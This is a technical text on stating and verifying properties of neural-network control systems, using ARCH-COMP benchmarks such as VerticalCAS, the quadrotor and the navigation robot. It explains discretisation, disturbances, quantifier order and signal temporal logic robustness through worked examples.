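A property can apply at every instant or only at certain moments. The pendulum benchmark has both versions, one covering all times from 0.5 s to 1 s and the other covering steps 10 to 20 of a discrete-time model. Signal temporal logic, covered in a later section, can also be interpreted either way.

Sasaki and colleagues obtain the discrete-time models by forward Euler integration:

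x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k))·Δt

This formula uses the rate of change at the start of a step for the whole step. It is exact if the rate is constant during the step, as in the small loop with sample-and-hold. Otherwise it introduces an error, which is usually smaller for shorter steps.

Consider a cart with position p and speed v, whose acceleration is the command u. The controller reads the speed once per second and commands u = −2v, which a network can compute as 2·ReLU(−v) − 2·ReLU(v). The cart starts at p = 0 with v = 2, so the first command is −4. During the first second,

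p(t) = 2t − 2t².

The cart moves forward to 0.5, reverses, and is back at 0 when the controller takes its next reading. Its velocity is now −2, so the next command is 4, and the cart repeats the movement in the other direction.

| Time | True position | True speed | Position according to forward Euler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 s | 0.5 | 0 | – |
| 1 s | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 1.5 s | −0.5 | 0 | – |
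| 2 s | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose there are walls at −0.4 and 0.4. The cart is exactly halfway between them at every reading, yet it hits a wall in the first second.

Forward Euler gives a third answer, position 2, because it moves the cart at speed 2 for the whole first second. With walls at −1 and 1, the Euler model would report a collision even though the real cart would be safe at all times. The error can also hide a collision. If the cart starts from rest with an acceleration of 1, it travels 0.5 in the first second, but forward Euler leaves it at 0.

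### Disturbances and who chooses them

A bound on a disturbance restricts its values but not how they change over time. JuliaReach treats the error w in the unicycle's acceleration as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover an error that varies during the run.

Letting the disturbance vary over time can change whether a property holds. With a control period of 1.5 s, the small loop multiplies the state by −0.5 at each step. Suppose each step also adds a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1. If the disturbance is constant, the state settles at a value between −0.067 and 0.067. If the disturbance switches between 0.1 and −0.1 at every step, the state can alternate between 0.2 and −0.2 forever. The property "the state eventually stays between −0.1 and 0.1" therefore holds for constant disturbances but fails for the switching one.

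Whether the disturbance is random or as harmful as possible also matters. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) studies a car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill and has to gain momentum by rocking back and forth. The network commands −1, 0 or 1, and a disturbance of up to w is added to the command. In simulations with random disturbances, the size of w did not affect the longest time the car needed to reach the top. When the disturbance always opposed the car, the car reached the top only for w below 0.5. The paper's method could prove success for every possible disturbance up to w = 0.25.

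If the disturbance is random, the property is a claim about probability. If it is adversarial, the property must hold for every possible sequence of values. If the designer can choose the values, the property needs to hold for only one sequence.

### VerticalCAS: a pilot with a choice

VerticalCAS is a notional collision-avoidance system that Julian and Kochenderfer based loosely on an early prototype of ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu. Once per second, it advises the pilot of one aircraft, the ownship, on how to avoid another, the intruder. A near mid-air collision occurs when the two are less than 100 ft apart vertically and 500 ft horizontally.

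The state consists of the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship (h), the ownship's climb rate (v), the time until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation (τ), and the previous advisory. There are nine possible advisories and nine networks, one for each previous advisory. The current network receives h, v and τ and gives each advisory a score, and the system issues the one with the highest score. If the pilot then accelerates at a rate a, the state one second later is

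h(k+1) = h(k) − v(k) − a/2
v(k+1) = v(k) + a.

The advisory does not fully determine the acceleration a. After "climb at least 1500" (CL1500), the pilot can choose g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, which are about 8.05, 9.39 and 10.73 ft/s². Once the climb rate complies with a repeated advisory, a is zero.

In the benchmark, the intruder starts 129 to 133 ft below the ownship, with τ = 25 s. The ownship is descending towards it at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 ft/s. After each of the next ten steps, h must be above 100 or below −100, "for all possible choices of acceleration by the pilot". Tools that cannot handle all the choices efficiently may instead always use the middle acceleration, or always use the "worst" one, which brings the ownship closer to the intruder. CORA and CROWN-Reach ran both versions, and JuliaReach ran only the middle one. The tools agreed wherever they ran the same case.

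| Initial climb rate | Always middle | Always "worst" | Does the property hold for all choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −19.5 ft/s | Verified | Verified | Not settled by these runs |
| −22.5 ft/s | Verified | Falsified | No |
| −25.5 ft/s | Falsified | Falsified | No |
| −28.5 ft/s | Falsified | Falsified | No |

A falsified run is enough to disprove the property as written, which is false for three of the four climb rates. A verified "always middle" run shows only that the property holds for a pilot who always accelerates at the middle rate. At −22.5 ft/s, a pilot who accelerates more gently violates the property.

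Even "always worst" does not cover every pilot. It selects the most harmful acceleration for the next step, but a less harmful one could lead to a worse advisory later.

The benchmark's scenario comes from *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020), which did check all the choices. With three accelerations per step, the paper's faster method had to consider 3^k cases for k steps, which is 729 for six steps and would be 59,049 for ten. It found that the ownship is safe at −19.5 ft/s after each of the first six steps. This result covers only three accelerations, whereas Julian and Kochenderfer let the pilot choose any value between g/4 and g/3.

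At −22.5 ft/s, Akintunde and colleagues found a violation after three steps, in which the system advises CL1500 each time and the pilot accelerates at g/4. The equations above are enough to check it by hand, starting from h = −129:

| Step | h with a = g/4 | h with a = 7g/24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −110.5 | −111.2 |
| 2 | −100.1 | −102.8 |
| 3 | −97.7 | −103.8 |
| 4 | −103.4 | −114.1 |

The gentler pilot enters the forbidden range by 2.3 ft, and the middle pilot misses it by 2.8 ft. With margins this small, the discretisation matters too. Forward Euler would omit the term a/2 from the equation for h. At −19.5 ft/s, with CL1500 and a = g/4, it would give h = −98.1 after two steps, which is a violation, instead of the correct value of −106.1.

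### What ten steps cover

The meaning of the VerticalCAS property depends on the horizon. The time τ until the aircraft lose horizontal separation starts at 25 s and falls by 1 s at each step, so the ten steps end at τ = 15 s. No near mid-air collision can have occurred by then, because the aircraft are still horizontally separated. The property only requires a vertical gap of more than 100 ft from τ = 24 s to τ = 15 s.

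A violation may therefore be harmless. In the run above, the gap falls below 100 ft at τ = 22 s, but if the system kept advising CL1500, the ownship would pass about 630 ft above the intruder at τ = 0. Conversely, a run that satisfies the property for ten steps could still end in a near mid-air collision during the next fifteen seconds.

Julian and Kochenderfer checked the more relevant condition by starting from every encounter in their model at τ = 40 s with no active advisory and computing which states the aircraft could reach at τ = 0. They proved that no collision was possible if the intruder flew level and the pilot's acceleration stayed within the stated limits. The proof failed when they allowed accelerations of up to g/2.

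The guarantee also failed when the pilot could follow an advisory up to three seconds old. The ownship could then keep reversing direction, always a few seconds too late. A rule against reversing the advisory more than once restored the guarantee. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) adds that a pilot who responds late may be accelerating in the opposite direction. The ARCH-COMP version has no delay, so its results apply only to a pilot who responds at once.

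### Units and signs

One of the two errors in the written description of VerticalCAS is the unit used for the advisories. Sasaki and colleagues give them in feet per second, as in "climb at least 1500 ft/s", which is faster than sound. The original paper uses feet per minute, as do Julian and Kochenderfer's *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). The same error appears in the earlier paper by Akintunde and colleagues.

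The correct target of 1500 ft/min is 25 ft/s. An ownship that starts at −22.5 ft/s and accelerates at the middle rate passes that speed after six steps and then stops accelerating. With a target of 1500 ft/s, it would keep accelerating through all ten steps. This difference doesn't change the verdict in the run worked out above, because the violation comes earlier, but it could matter in other encounters.

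The second error is in the equation for τ. The text correctly states that τ decreases by one each second, but the equation adds one, so τ would rise from 25 to 35. Since τ is an input to the networks, this could change their advice. The original paper subtracts the time step. τ also decreases in CORA's plots and in the code in JuliaReach's *Vertical Collision Avoidance System (VerticalCAS)*, so the error does not seem to have affected either tool's results.

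JuliaReach's code may also give the networks the climb rate in the wrong unit. It multiplies the rate by 60 when checking whether the pilot is complying, but not when preparing the network's input. For that input, it divides the rate by 5,000, the width of the original paper's range of −2,500 to 2,500 ft/min. This suggests that the networks are meant to take feet per minute, in which case the climb rate they receive is sixty times too small. The evidence is weak, because the divisor for altitude does not match the original range. Either way, the unit of each network input is part of the system's definition.

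### A checklist

Anyone writing a property should first state each of the following. The examples use the benchmarks' definitions, with units and signs corrected.

| What to state | Single Pendulum | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| State variables and units | Angle from upright, angular velocity | h in ft, v in ft/s, τ in s, previous advisory |
| Plant equations and constants | d²θ/dt² = 2·sin θ + 8·T | The equations for h and v above; τ falls by 1 per step |
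| Initial set | Angle 1 to 1.175, velocity 0 to 0.2 | h from −133 to −129, four climb rates, τ = 25, "clear of conflict" |
| Network inputs, outputs and scaling | Output is the torque T; no scaling given | Scaled h, v and τ; highest of nine scores wins |
| Control period and any delay | 0.05 s, no delay given | 1 s, no pilot delay |
| What happens between readings | Torque stays constant | Acceleration stays constant |
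| When the property applies | Every instant from 0.5 s to 1 s | After each of steps 1 to 10 |
| Disturbances and how they may vary | None | Up to three accelerations, with a new choice each second |
| Who chooses them | – | The pilot; the property must hold for every choice |

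## Stating safety, reachability, reach-avoid and invariance

Once the closed loop is specified, stating a property still requires choosing the sets that the state must enter or avoid, the times at which it must do so, and the order of "for all" and "there exists". Most requirements on controllers fall into a few classes that differ in these choices.

In the table below, a run is one trajectory of the closed loop that starts from one state in the initial set, under one allowed disturbance. Its state at time t is x(t). U is an unsafe set, S a permitted set, G a goal set and T the horizon, while ∈ means "is in" and ∉ means "is not in". Each condition must hold for every run.

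| Class | Condition on every run | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety over a horizon | For all t in [0, T], x(t) ∉ U | One run, up to its first unsafe moment |
| Finite-horizon containment | For all t in [0, T], x(t) ∈ S | One run, up to a moment outside S |
| Goal at a fixed time | x(T) ∈ G | One run that is outside G at T |
| Reaching within a window | For some t in [0, T], x(t) ∈ G | One run that misses G for the whole window |
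| Reaching by D and staying until T | For some s in [0, D], x(t) ∈ G for all t in [s, T] | One run that is outside G at some time in [D, T] |
| Reach-avoid | x(t) ∉ U for all t in [0, T], and x(t) ∈ G for some t in [0, T] | One run that enters U or misses G |
| Invariance of S | If x(0) ∈ S, then x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0 | One run from S, up to a moment outside S |
| Reaching with no deadline | For some t ≥ 0, x(t) ∈ G | No finite run |

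Safety and containment are the same property if S consists of everything outside U. They are easy to confuse when the sets are boxes, because a state is in a box only if every variable is in its interval. TORA's containment property therefore fails as soon as one of its four variables leaves its interval. Attitude Control has an unsafe box in six variables, so the rotating body is safe as long as at least one variable is outside its interval.

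The specification for a controller that observes the plant through a camera needs another "for all", over estimation errors, because the controller acts on a state estimate that may be wrong. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) require the state to stay out of the failure set at all times up to the horizon, for every allowed sequence of estimation errors and every disturbance. Their method works backwards from the failure set to compute the backward reachable tube, which for a fixed controller is the set of states from which some allowed errors and disturbances lead to failure within the horizon. The loop is safe if no starting state is in the tube.

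For the small loop that halves its state at every step, suppose the unsafe set is [0.2, 0.4] and the horizon is two steps. Initial states in [0.2, 0.4] are in the unsafe set at step 0, those in [0.4, 0.8] reach it at step 1, and those in [0.8, 1.6] reach it at step 2. The tube is the union of these intervals, [0.2, 1.6].

### What a single run can refute

Learn TLA+'s *Temporal Properties*, part of a guide to a software specification language, distinguishes safety properties (the system does nothing bad) from liveness properties (the system always does something good). A finite run can refute a safety property such as "the car never collides", because nothing later can undo a collision, but it cannot refute a liveness property such as "the car eventually reaches its set speed", because the car might still do so after the run ends.

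A deadline removes this difficulty. A ten-second recording can refute "the car reaches its set speed within ten seconds". It has to cover the full ten seconds, whereas a recording of a collision can stop at the impact. All the ARCH-COMP properties have a finite horizon, so in principle a finite run could refute any of them.

A single run that leaves the set disproves invariance. Proving invariance is hard and requires an extra argument, as does proving any property over an unlimited horizon. "The state eventually settles in G and stays there forever" is even harder to check, because no finite run can disprove it.

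### Two readings of "reaches the goal within T"

"Reachability" has two nearly opposite uses. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, the reachability problem is whether the system can get from some initial state to an unsafe one. A single such run makes the answer "yes", which means the system is unsafe. In the ARCH-COMP benchmarks, a reachability specification requires every run to reach a goal.

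The benchmark version has two readings, which differ in the order of the quantifiers:

- Own arrival time: for every run, there is a time t in [0, T] with x(t) ∈ G.
- Common arrival time: there is a time t in [0, T] such that x(t) ∈ G for every run.

A common arrival time is the stronger requirement. An example is the earlier small loop with the initial set [0.4, 1], the goal [0.2, 0.4] and two control steps.

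| Start | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | In the goal at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Step 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Steps 1 and 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Steps 0 and 1 |

The run from every starting state reaches the goal. Runs starting from 0.4 to 0.8 are in the goal at step 1, and those starting from 0.8 to 1 are in it at step 2. But no single step works for all of them, because the run from 1 is in the goal only at step 2, when the run from 0.4 has already left. Showing that there is no common arrival time requires both runs, since each one does reach the goal.

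The difference matters for tools that compute reachable sets. In this example the sets are [0.4, 1], [0.2, 0.5] and [0.1, 0.25], and none of them lies inside the goal. A tool that checks for a single time when the whole set is inside the goal would fail, even though every run reaches the goal. Splitting the initial set at 0.8 fixes this, because each part then lies entirely inside the goal at its own time.

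Tools often prove a stronger property than either reading. Two of the TORA controllers must bring the cart into a goal region "within" 5 s, but the script in JuliaReach's *Translational Oscillations by a Rotational Actuator (TORA)* checks only whether the last computed set, at 5 s, is inside the goal. The unicycle has 10 s to reach its goal, and Sasaki and colleagues report that JuliaReach evaluates the state at exactly t = 10 because simulations enter the goal only at the last moment. A check at a fixed time proves both readings if it succeeds, but if it fails, the benchmark's property may still hold because the runs could have passed through the goal earlier.

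### Staying for a while and staying forever

If the state must reach the goal set G by a deadline D and stay there until a finite horizon T, the requirement is equivalent to being in G at every time from D to T. A state that arrives by D and stays until T is in G throughout [D, T]. Conversely, a state that is in G throughout [D, T] has arrived by D and stayed. The specification therefore doesn't need a nested time condition, which would require that the state is in G at some time s and remains there at all later times t.

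If the author gives no separate deadline, D equals T and the interval [D, T] shrinks to a single moment. By this equivalence, "reaches the goal by T and stays until T" then means only that the state is in the goal at T, so a run that enters the goal at the last instant satisfies it.

Containment for a finite time is much weaker than invariance. Suppose the small loop has a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1 at each step, and the state starts between −0.1 and 0.1. After one step the state is between −0.15 and 0.15, and after two it is between −0.175 and 0.175. The property "the state stays in [−0.15, 0.15]" is therefore true for one step and false for two. The interval [−0.2, 0.2] is invariant because halving any state in it gives a value between −0.1 and 0.1, and the disturbance changes that value by at most 0.1.

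Invariance also covers more starting states, since it must hold from every state in the set. A cart that starts slowly in the middle of a track may never reach either end. But the set of all states with the cart on the track is not invariant, because it includes states where the cart is near an end and moving toward it too fast to stop. So proofs of invariance usually need a smaller set that also limits the speed.

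### The navigation benchmark in full

*Inner and Outer Reachability for the Verification of Control Systems* (Goubault and Putot, 2019) describes the typical verification task as proving that a system will eventually reach a region while avoiding an unsafe set. Of the twelve benchmarks, only the navigation benchmark requires both, and it requires the system to be in the region at an exact time rather than eventually.

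A robot has position (x, y), heading θ and speed ν, and obeys

dx/dt = ν·cos θ, dy/dt = ν·sin θ, dθ/dt = u₁, dν/dt = u₂.

The network reads all four variables every 0.2 s and returns the turning rate u₁ and the acceleration u₂, each between −1 and 1. The sets are:

- Initial set: x and y from 2.9 to 3.1, θ = 0, ν = 0
- Obstacle O: x and y both from 1 to 2, at any heading and speed
- Goal G: x and y both from −0.5 to 0.5, at any heading and speed

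The straight line from (3, 3) to (0, 0) runs along the obstacle's diagonal, so the robot has to go around. It also starts at rest and facing away from the goal. With p(t) for the position at time t, the property is

for every start: [for all t in [0, 6], p(t) ∉ O] and p(6) ∈ G.

Its negation, which describes a counterexample, is

for some start: [for some t in [0, 6], p(t) ∈ O] or p(6) ∉ G.

In coordinates, a run violates the property if 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 and 1 ≤ y ≤ 2 at the same moment, or if x or y is below −0.5 or above 0.5 at 6 s. Touching the obstacle's edge counts as a collision. The model treats the robot as a point, so a round robot of radius r would require enlarging the obstacle by r on all sides. The goal allows any speed, so the robot may be passing through it at 6 s and leave a moment later.

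Now suppose the robot may reach the goal at any time up to 6 s. The condition p(6) ∈ G becomes "for some t in [0, 6], p(t) ∈ G", and its negation becomes "for all t in [0, 6], p(t) ∉ G". A counterexample to this part must miss the goal during the entire run, not just at the end. The author also has to decide whether the robot must still avoid the obstacle after it has arrived. If not, the property is

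for every start: for some t in [0, 6], p(t) ∈ G and p(s) ∉ O for all s in [0, t].

This version nests one time condition inside another. Signal temporal logic, covered in the next section, has an "until" operator for this. Three hypothetical runs show how the versions differ.

| Run | Goal at 6 s, avoid throughout | Goal by 6 s, avoid throughout | Goal by 6 s, avoid until arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
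| Avoids the obstacle, reaches the goal and parks there | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Avoids the obstacle, crosses the goal and is outside it at 6 s | Violated | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Reaches the goal, drives back and hits the obstacle before 6 s | Violated | Violated | Satisfied |

### All twelve benchmarks

The table classifies the 2026 AINNCS properties as Sasaki and colleagues define them. There are fourteen in all because TORA and the double pendulum each have two. The table omits units where the benchmark gives none.

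| Benchmark | Class | When | Initial set | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Safety | 0 to 5 s | Gap 79 to 100, own speed 30 to 30.2, lead car's speed 32 to 32.2 | Gap ≥ 10 + 1.4·v_ego, where v_ego is the car's own speed |
| TORA, ReLU controller | Containment | 0 to 20 s | [0.6, 0.7] × [−0.7, −0.6] × [−0.4, −0.3] × [0.5, 0.6] | All four variables in [−2, 2] |
| TORA, sigmoid and tanh controllers | Reaching within a window | 0 to 5 s | [−0.77, −0.75] × [−0.45, −0.43] × [0.51, 0.54] × [−0.3, −0.28] | Cart position in [−0.1, 0.2], cart speed in [−0.9, −0.6] |
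| Unicycle | Reaching within a window | 0 to 10 s | [9.5, 9.55] × [−4.5, −4.45] × [2.1, 2.11] × [1.5, 1.51] | Position within ±0.6 and ±0.2, heading within ±0.06, speed within ±0.3 |
| VerticalCAS | Safety | Steps 1 to 10 | h from −133 to −129 ft, four climb rates | h > 100 or h < −100 |
| Single pendulum | Containment after a delay | 0.5 to 1 s | Angle 1 to 1.175, angular velocity 0 to 0.2 | Angle in [0, 1] |
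| Double pendulum, less robust | Containment | 0 to 1 s | All four variables in [1, 1.3] | All in [−1.7, 2] |
| Double pendulum, more robust | Containment | 0 to 0.4 s | The same | All in [−1.5, 1.5] |
| Airplane | Containment | 0 to 2 s | Three velocities and three angles in [0, 1], the rest 0 | Sideways position and all three angles in [−1, 1] |
| Attitude Control | Safety | 0 to 3 s | Six intervals of width 0.01 | Never in all six unsafe intervals at once |
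| Quadrotor | Reaching and staying (ambiguous) | 5 s horizon | Positions and velocities within ±0.4, the rest 0 | Altitude in [0.94, 1.06] |
| Spacecraft docking | Safety | 0 to 40 s | Both positions 70 to 106, both velocities within ±0.28 | Speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054·distance |
| Navigation | Reach-avoid, goal at a fixed time | 0 to 6 s; goal at 6 s | x and y in [2.9, 3.1], at rest | Avoid [1, 2] × [1, 2], end in [−0.5, 0.5] × [−0.5, 0.5] |
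| CartPole | Containment after a delay | 8 to 10 s | Position and angle within ±0.1, their speeds within ±0.05 | Position, angle and angular velocity within ±0.001 |

Ten of the fourteen properties are safety or containment properties, with a single "for all" over time. Two have a single "for some". The navigation property combines two conditions, neither nested in the other. Only the quadrotor property is worded in a way that could require nested time conditions. The single pendulum and CartPole properties describe settling, but they need no nesting because they specify the time by which the system must have settled.

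Small changes to the sets can reverse a verdict. The script in JuliaReach's *Inverted Pendulum* proves the single pendulum property for starting angles up to 1.175. In a second scenario with angles up to 1.2, it refutes the property by finding a violation from the top corner of the set at the start of the time window, between 0.5 and 0.509 s.

The same script shows how the quantifiers affect the test. For a proof, every computed set in the window from 0.5 to 1 s must be entirely outside the unsafe region. For a refutation, one computed set entirely inside it is enough, provided the set's time interval is within the window.

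The published scripts do not always use the benchmark's numbers. JuliaReach's *Airplane* script limits the sideways position to ±0.5, and its run from the highest corner of the initial set violates the property within four control periods. That run would not refute the 2026 property, which has a limit of ±1. With the wider limit, JuliaReach found a violation from the same corner within seven periods.

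In the docking property, some starting states are already close to the speed limit. The fastest starting speed is 0.28·√2, or about 0.396, and the limit at the nearest starting position is about 0.403. JuliaReach's *Spacecraft Docking* halves the range of starting velocities and then compares the highest speed in each computed set with the lowest limit in that set. The formula printed in the script omits the square roots needed to calculate speed and distance, although the code includes them. As printed, the formula would set a limit above 20 on the squared speed, far higher than any starting state reaches.

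The description of Attitude Control is contradictory. It first specifies that the system should not reach the unsafe set, then gives the aim as showing that this specification does not hold. The reported results from CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verify avoidance, so they evidently follow the first statement rather than the second.

### What "stabilize" means for the quadrotor

The quadrotor, a drone, starts at an altitude between −0.4 and 0.4. Its controller should "stabilize" the altitude to the range from 0.94 to 1.06 and "remain within these bounds with a time horizon of 5 s". The benchmark's text calls this variable the attitude (the drone's orientation), but the equations and the list of variables show that it is the altitude.

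The sentence leaves open when the drone must have arrived and whether it may overshoot first. For example, one drone might enter the range at 2 s, rise above it, return at 4 s and stay until 5 s. Another might climb slowly, enter the range at 4.9 s and still be climbing through it at 5 s.

| Possible reading | Overshooting drone | Slow drone |
|---|---|---|
| In the range at some time up to 5 s | Satisfied | Satisfied |
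| In the range at 5 s | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Enters by 5 s and stays until 5 s | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Enters by 5 s and never leaves before 5 s after first entering | Violated | Satisfied |
| In the range from 4 s to 5 s | Satisfied | Violated |
| Enters by 5 s and then stays forever | Undecided at 5 s | Undecided at 5 s |

As explained earlier, "in the range at 5 s" and "enters by 5 s and stays until 5 s" are equivalent. Only the reading that forbids leaving after the first entry has truly nested conditions. The reading with a settling time is probably closest to what an engineer wants, but the benchmark doesn't give one, and the 4 s in the table is only an example.

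JuliaReach's quadrotor script computes the reachable sets for the whole 5 s flight but compares only the last one with the altitude range, so it proves only that the altitude is within the range at the end. The drone could leave the range and return before then, or leave immediately afterwards. The proof also starts from a set with 1% of the original width in each of the six uncertain variables, which is a trillionth of the original volume.

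CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the benchmark from the full initial set. Sasaki and colleagues do not state which reading these two proofs cover. The result tables for all three tools label the quadrotor property "reach", but they also use that label for the single pendulum, where the requirement is to stay in a range for half a second.

The JuliaReach script for a related quadrotor problem is much more explicit. The drone may overshoot, but its altitude must stay below 1.4. The altitude must also be above 0.9 from 1 s onwards and between 0.98 and 1.02 at 5 s.

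## Writing requirements in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as a distance or an altitude. A formula combines comparisons, such as "the gap is at least 50", using "and", "or", "not" and a few temporal operators, each with a time interval. The plain-English requirement that the quadrotor "stabilize" its altitude had six plausible readings, and each needs its own STL formula.

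Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced signal temporal logic in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*. They started from MITL, a real-time logic for signals that are either true or false, and added a way to turn real values into truth values. The logic was originally used for monitoring, in which a program checks one recorded run of a system against a formula. Their fuller account, *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, includes case studies on memory chips.

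### Syntax and meaning

The smallest formula is a predicate, a condition of the form h(x) > 0 on the state x at one moment, where h returns a number. For example, "the altitude is below 1.4" is written 1.4 − altitude > 0. Larger formulas combine smaller ones, here written φ and ψ.

Every formula has a true-or-false meaning and a numerical one, called the robustness, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, proposed such a many-valued meaning for a related logic, MTL, and Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, developed it for real-valued signals. This robustness is unrelated to a network's robustness to perturbed inputs.

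| Formula | True at time t if | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| h(x) > 0 | h(x(t)) is positive | h(x(t)) |
| not φ | φ is false at t | Minus the robustness of φ |
| φ and ψ | Both are true at t | The smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | At least one is true at t | The larger of the two values |
| always[a,b] φ | φ is true at every time from t + a to t + b | The smallest value of φ in that interval |
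| eventually[a,b] φ | φ is true at some time from t + a to t + b | The largest value of φ in that interval |
| φ until[a,b] ψ | ψ is true at some time s from t + a to t + b, and φ is true from t to s | For each s, take the smaller of ψ's value at s and φ's lowest value from t to s; then take the largest result |

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at time 0. The implication "φ → ψ" is short for "(not φ) or ψ". Many papers use □ or G for "always" and ◇ or F for "eventually".

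The intervals count from the moment the formula is evaluated, not from the start of the run. In "always[0,10] eventually[0,2] φ", a new two-second window starts at every moment of the first ten seconds.

STL conventions differ in small ways. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) counts a predicate as true only if h is above zero, whereas *An Operator-based approach to STL* (Rousseas and Dimarogonas, 2026) also accepts zero. A robustness of exactly 0 therefore does not show whether the run satisfies the formula. In Maler and Ničković's version of "until", φ need not hold at the first moment or at the moment when ψ becomes true.

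### Robustness of a short run

Suppose a quadrotor overshoots its target, and its altitude is recorded once per second. Let "level" be the predicate that the altitude is in the required range, 0.94 to 1.06, with h = 0.06 − |altitude − 1|.

| Time | Altitude | Robustness of "level" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | −0.94 |
| 1 s | 0.70 | −0.24 |
| 2 s | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 3 s | 1.10 | −0.04 |
| 4 s | 1.03 | 0.03 |
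| 5 s | 1.01 | 0.05 |

The robustness of "always[0,1] level" at each time is the smaller of two neighbouring values: −0.94, −0.24, −0.04, −0.04 and 0.03 for the times 0 to 4 s. The largest of these is 0.03, so "eventually[0,4] always[0,1] level" has a robustness of 0.03. Other formulas give other results for the same recording:

| Formula | Robustness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| eventually[0,5] level | 0.06 | Satisfied |
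| always[4,5] level | 0.03 | Satisfied |
| eventually[0,4] always[0,1] level | 0.03 | Satisfied |
| eventually[0,3] always[0,2] level | −0.04 | Violated |
| (altitude < 1.2) until[0,5] level | 0.06 | Satisfied |

One of the six readings was that the drone never leaves the range before 5 s once it has entered. This is awkward to write with the operators above, because their intervals are relative and "until 5 s" is a fixed time. Maler and Ničković also define operators that look backwards, including "once", which means that something was true at some earlier moment or is true now. With it, the formula is

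always[0,5] (once[0,5] level → level).

Its robustness is −0.04, because at 3 s the drone has already been in the range but is now above it.

The cruise-control requirement is a single "always":

always[0,5] (distance − 10 − 1.4·v_ego ≥ 0)

The worst start in the initial set has the smallest distance, 79, and the highest speed, 30.2. The safe distance there is 10 + 1.4·30.2 = 52.28, which leaves a margin of 26.72. Since "always" takes the smallest margin over the 5 s, the robustness of a run from this start is at most 26.72. It is lower if the margin shrinks after the lead car brakes.

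The robustness value is a margin in the predicate's units and is not always a distance. In cruise control, increasing the speed by one unit lowers the value by 1.4, while reducing the distance by one unit lowers it by 1.

### The horizon of a formula

A formula's horizon is the length of run needed to evaluate it. One can compute it from the inside out:

- A predicate has horizon 0.
- "Not" leaves the horizon unchanged.
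- "And", "or" and "→" take the longer of the two horizons.
- "Always[a,b]" and "eventually[a,b]" add b.
- "Until[a,b]" adds b to the longer of the two horizons.

The formula "eventually[0,4] always[0,1] level" has horizon 4 + 1 = 5 s, so the recording above is just long enough.

This sum is a useful check on published formulas. A benchmark about five cars driving in a row had the following requirement in Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2019), in *ARCH-COMP 2019 Category Report*:

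always[0,65] eventually[0,30] always[0,20] (y5 − y4 ≥ 8)

Here y4 and y5 are the positions of two of the cars. The horizon is 115 s, but the benchmark's fixed input format covers only 100 s. Later editions shortened the last interval to [0,5], which brings the horizon to 100 s. In 2026, a requirement for an engine's fuel controller still has a horizon of 55 s, although the stated minimum simulation time is 51 s.

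If a run ends before a requirement's time interval does, the result depends on the convention for handling the missing part. Under Maler and Ničković's definitions, "eventually" fails unless its condition comes true before the run ends, whereas "always" is checked only over the part of its interval that the run covers. A 51 s run would therefore miss a violation of the fuel requirement at 53 s.

### A levitating magnet

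ARCH-COMP has a category for falsification, the search for a run that violates a requirement. The requirements are temporal-logic formulas, and the models are executable, mostly in the simulation program Simulink. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, which had eight tools. These tools only need to run the model, so the controller can be of any type, including a recurrent network, which carries information from one evaluation to the next.

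In one benchmark, a neural network controls a magnet that floats above an electromagnet. The input to the loop is the target position Ref, which can change during the run but stays between 1 and 3. The output is the actual position Pos. The requirement is

always[1,37] ( |Pos − Ref| > α + β·|Ref| → eventually[0,2] always[0,1] |Pos − Ref| < α + β·|Ref| )

with α = 0.005 and β = 0.03. From the inside out, it means:

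- **α + β·|Ref|** is the permitted error. For Ref = 2 it is 0.005 + 0.06 = 0.065.
- **always[0,1]** requires the error to stay below this bound for one second.
- **eventually[0,2]** gives the magnet up to two seconds to begin such a second.
- **The implication** applies the requirement only at moments when the error is above the bound.
- **always[1,37]** repeats the check at every moment from 1 s to 37 s. The first second is exempt.

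The horizon is 37 + 2 + 1 = 40 s, the length of the simulation.

Suppose Ref jumps from 1 to 2 at 10 s. The error is now about 1, so a full second in which it stays below 0.065 must start no later than 12 s. A magnet that enters this range at 11.5 s and leaves it at 12.2 s violates the requirement.

Khandait and colleagues describe the controller's task as eventually stabilizing the magnet around the new target, but the formula requires less. After one second in the band, the magnet may leave again, and it then has another two seconds to return. A magnet that alternates between one second in the band and two seconds outside it until the end satisfies the formula, even though it spends two thirds of the time outside the band.

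Maler and Ničković give a similar formula for circuits, in which the signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units of an external trigger and then stay there for 300. In the magnet's formula, the trigger is the error itself, whether it comes from a change of target or something else.

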